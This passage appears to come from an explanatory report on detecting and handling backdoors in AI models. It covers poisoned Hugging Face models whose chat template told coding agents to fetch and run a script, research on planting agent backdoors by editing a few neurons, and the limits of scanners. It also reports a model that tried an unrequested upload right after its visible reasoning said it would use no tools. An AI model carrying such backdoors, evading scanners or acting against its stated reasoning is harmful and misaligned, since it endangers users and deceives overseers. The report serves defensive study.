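| Poisoned examples | Poisonous data points (IBM) |
| Trigger | Backdoor key (IBM), backdoor perturbation (Anomalee) |
| Clean set | Bona fide training data (IBM) |
| Repair | Sanitize or remediate (IBM) |
| Model | Machine-learned decision-making system (Anomalee) |
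| Clean accuracy | Training accuracy (IBM) |
| Attack success rate | Adversarial accuracy (IBM) |

The terms "training accuracy" and "adversarial accuracy" are easy to misread. In most research, training accuracy is a network's accuracy on the examples it learned from, and adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked inputs it still classifies correctly, so a high value is good. In IBM's mode connectivity patent, however, adversarial accuracy is the attacker's success rate, so a high value means the repair has failed.

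## What companies disclose about their own practice

A company's blog posts and papers are usually better evidence of what it does about backdoors than its patents are. But many of them describe research or give customers advice, which doesn't show that the company checks its own models in the same way.

### Scanning files and scanning weights

Microsoft offers malware scanning for the files of "high-visibility models" in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In February 2026 it announced the Haystack scanner as research and invited anyone with a potentially poisoned model to get in touch. It did not say whether it runs the scanner on the models in Foundry, so customers can't assume that anyone has checked those models for learned backdoors. When IBM released its activation clustering code, it also did not say whether it runs the code on the models it offers.

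Microsoft acknowledged that its scanner may miss fingerprints, which are triggers that a developer plants to recognise its own model. It had also not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound as well as text. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several, alongside a secure process for building models, deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and monitoring while they are in use. The scanner does not repair models, and AI News points out that the main option for a flagged model is to discard it.

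In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, published by the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel argue that learned backdoors are almost invisible to code review, static analysis (examining a program without running it) and software bills of materials, which list a product's components. A bill of materials can record which model a product contains, but not whether someone poisoned that model's training data.

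### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

File scanning has caught real attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models that users had downloaded 2,428 times. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of the five contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The other three told coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

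In that second attack, the attacker had put the instruction in the chat template, a short script stored with the model that formats every prompt. The attack looks like a backdoor with a trigger, but the model had not learned it, so replacing the template would remove it without changing the weights. An owner who sees a model misbehave in response to a particular phrase should therefore check the template before trying to repair the model.

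Checking a model once is not enough, because its publisher can change it later. The publisher of the two models with the Windows program uploaded the program first and did not change the template to activate it until 26 November, a day before Düzgün published the results. Anyone who inspected the template a week earlier would have found nothing wrong.

Düzgün's title counts every download as a victim, which is probably an exaggeration. People may download a model without running it, and 1,946 of these downloads were of the two models whose template had only just become dangerous. The scan looked for tampering with the files, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how common learned backdoors are.

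### Comparing a model with its original

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, all at Microsoft, reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that someone with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. They tested this on three open-weight models. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

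The edited models still did well on ordinary tests. One model's pass rate on a set of agent tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%, but an owner would notice this only by testing the original model too. The Haystack scanner would probably miss such an edit, because it relies on the model leaking poisoned examples it memorised in training, and an edited model may not have memorised any.

An employee or a stolen account could also provide the access needed to alter a model's weights. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, quotes Microsoft's warning that the integrity of weights matters for internally developed models as well as third-party ones.

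Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents based on the most capable models can identify the edits. In tests, a detector built by an AI agent flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints without access to the originals. It also flagged 9.7% of the clean ones, so on a website where few checkpoints had such an edit, most of its alarms would be false.

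*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that defenders need the original weights to detect backdoors reliably and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with its declared base, the model its publisher started from, before deployment and after every update.

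Comparing a checkpoint with the original is easy if it is supposed to be an exact copy. The defender calculates a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) and compares it with the hash of the original. But many shared checkpoints are fine-tuned or compressed versions, so their weights differ from the base for legitimate reasons. For these, the defender has to look at the pattern of the differences.

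Fine-tuning tends to change many weights slightly, because each step moves a weight in proportion to its gradient and most neurons have at least some effect on the loss over a varied dataset. Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, also changes many of them. An edit confined to a few neurons has to change them a lot to override the model's usual output.

A defender can measure this for each neuron. If w_j is the vector of neuron *j*'s weights in the base model and w_j′ the corresponding vector in the checkpoint, the relative change is

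r_j = ‖w_j′ − w_j‖ / ‖w_j‖

Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons whose weight vectors all have length 1. Fine-tuning changes every vector by 1%, while an attacker changes seven of them by 40%. The total change to the layer (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is about 1.1 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. But the largest per-neuron change r_j is 0.01 after fine-tuning and 0.4 after the attack, so the seven edited neurons stand out.

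### What a comparison cannot settle

A difference from the base model doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone deliberately changed the model to remove the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests. Someone could add a backdoor at the same time, and a user who compared the model's weights with the original's would already expect to find changes.

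Isolated changes are also specific to direct edits. A model that learns a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data learns it through the same gradient steps as everything else, so the resulting changes may be just as broad. If the base model already has a backdoor, it will be in both sets of weights and the comparison won't show it.

The table gives the results one would expect from each check, judging by how it works. Nobody has tested all these combinations.

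| What the attacker changed | Malware scan of the file | Comparison with the base weights | Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid a program in the model file | Can detect it | No difference | No use |
| Altered the chat template | Works only if it checks templates | No difference | Not designed for this |
| Edited a few neurons | No use | Large, isolated changes | Probably misses it |
| Poisoned the fine-tuning data | No use | Broad changes of unknown purpose | Often detects a fixed trigger |
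| Poisoned the base model | No use | No difference | Might work if the model memorised the poison |

Researchers are trying to find out where a model has changed and what the changed parts do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. In tests on models with planted problems, including backdoors, the comparison helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. Their work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The company's researchers had earlier described a related method on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The method tracks how a sleeper agent's features (recognisable patterns in its activations) change as the model and the data change.

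Comparing features could help with abliterated models and other checkpoints that differ from their base for innocent reasons. But these are research projects, as were Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, so they don't show what the company checks before releasing a model.

### Screening adapters before use

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before a company deploys them. Like Microsoft's scanner, the method is meant to help companies reject backdoored models rather than repair them.

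Adapters suit this kind of screening because a defender can examine the changes without the original weights. If an adapter has a backdoor, deleting the adapter restores the base model exactly, so no part of the backdoor remains. This no longer works once someone has merged the adapter into the weights and shared only the merged model, unless the defender can get the base model elsewhere.

Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running AI models, warns that companies deploy adapters without vetting or signing them, and recommends its own products as a solution. A digital signature shows who published an adapter and that nobody has altered it since. But a validly signed adapter can still be compromised if its publisher unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

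### The Qwen incident

Even when a model openly does something suspicious, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a backdoor. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes an incident that the AI company Cohere disclosed on 26 October 2026. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was asked to write a detection rule, which security software uses to recognise an attack. Instead, the model tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud service, just after writing in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocked the connection.

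Some observers suspected a backdoor that sends data to the model's developer. Three days later, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which reports the results of replaying the moment 64 times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so replaying can show whether an action is a fixed response or one of many possible continuations.

According to Wes, the destinations varied between replays. This is some evidence against a simple backdoor, since an attacker stealing data would need it sent to an address they control. A confused model might invent a plausible address each time, and if its training data contained many examples of code for Alibaba's cloud, it might well choose an address there.

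But the replays don't rule out a backdoor. Backdoors can respond to inexact triggers, and they don't always produce a fixed output. All 64 replays also started from the same situation, so they could not reveal a trigger that was absent from it. A stronger test would be to change parts of the prompt one at a time to see which caused the upload attempts, and to give the same task to comparable models from other developers. If those models also tried to upload the string, the task would be a more likely cause than a backdoor in Qwen.

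Comparing weights would not settle the question either. The suspicion was about Alibaba, which made the model, so the official weights are not a trusted reference. A match would show that nobody had altered Cohere's copy after Alibaba released the model, but not that the release was clean.

### Limiting permissions and replacing the model

Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload without anyone needing to know what caused it. Microsoft's advice on AI agents relies on the same principle. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in sandboxes and restricting their outgoing network traffic. It also recommends that a person approve any action with serious consequences, such as running a command or changing permissions.

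Coding agents make these limits more urgent. *Trained to betray*, a post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues published on 12 November 2026, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. An agent without access to passwords or the open internet can do much less damage if this happens.

Limiting a model's permissions doesn't help when its ordinary output causes the harm. A traffic-sign network with a backdoor can misread a stop sign without any special access, and a coding assistant can insert security holes with only permission to write code. The owner would have to detect the backdoor or check the output.

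Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft also make five recommendations to model vendors and to hubs such as Hugging Face:

- audit the weights with capable AI agents
- compare each model with its declared base
- test agent platforms with backdoored models
- show a model's origin and audit status before anyone can download or use it
- warn users that third-party models may be unsafe even if they pass an audit

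None of these involves repairing a model. The researchers give users similar advice, such as choosing official, traceable releases and not treating a model's popularity as evidence of safety.

This preference for replacement makes sense when a clean original exists. If an attacker has altered a company's copy of a public model, the company can download the official version again and check its hash. This takes far less work than a repair and leaves no doubt that the attacker's changes are gone. A company that has fine-tuned the model on its own data can repeat the fine-tuning from the clean base if it has kept the data and the data is clean.

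Replacement is much harder for the developer of the original model. If poison entered the pretraining data, the developer may have no earlier clean version to return to and may be unable to afford retraining. Microsoft's advice is mainly for people who distribute, modify or use models, so it doesn't cover what a developer in that position should do.
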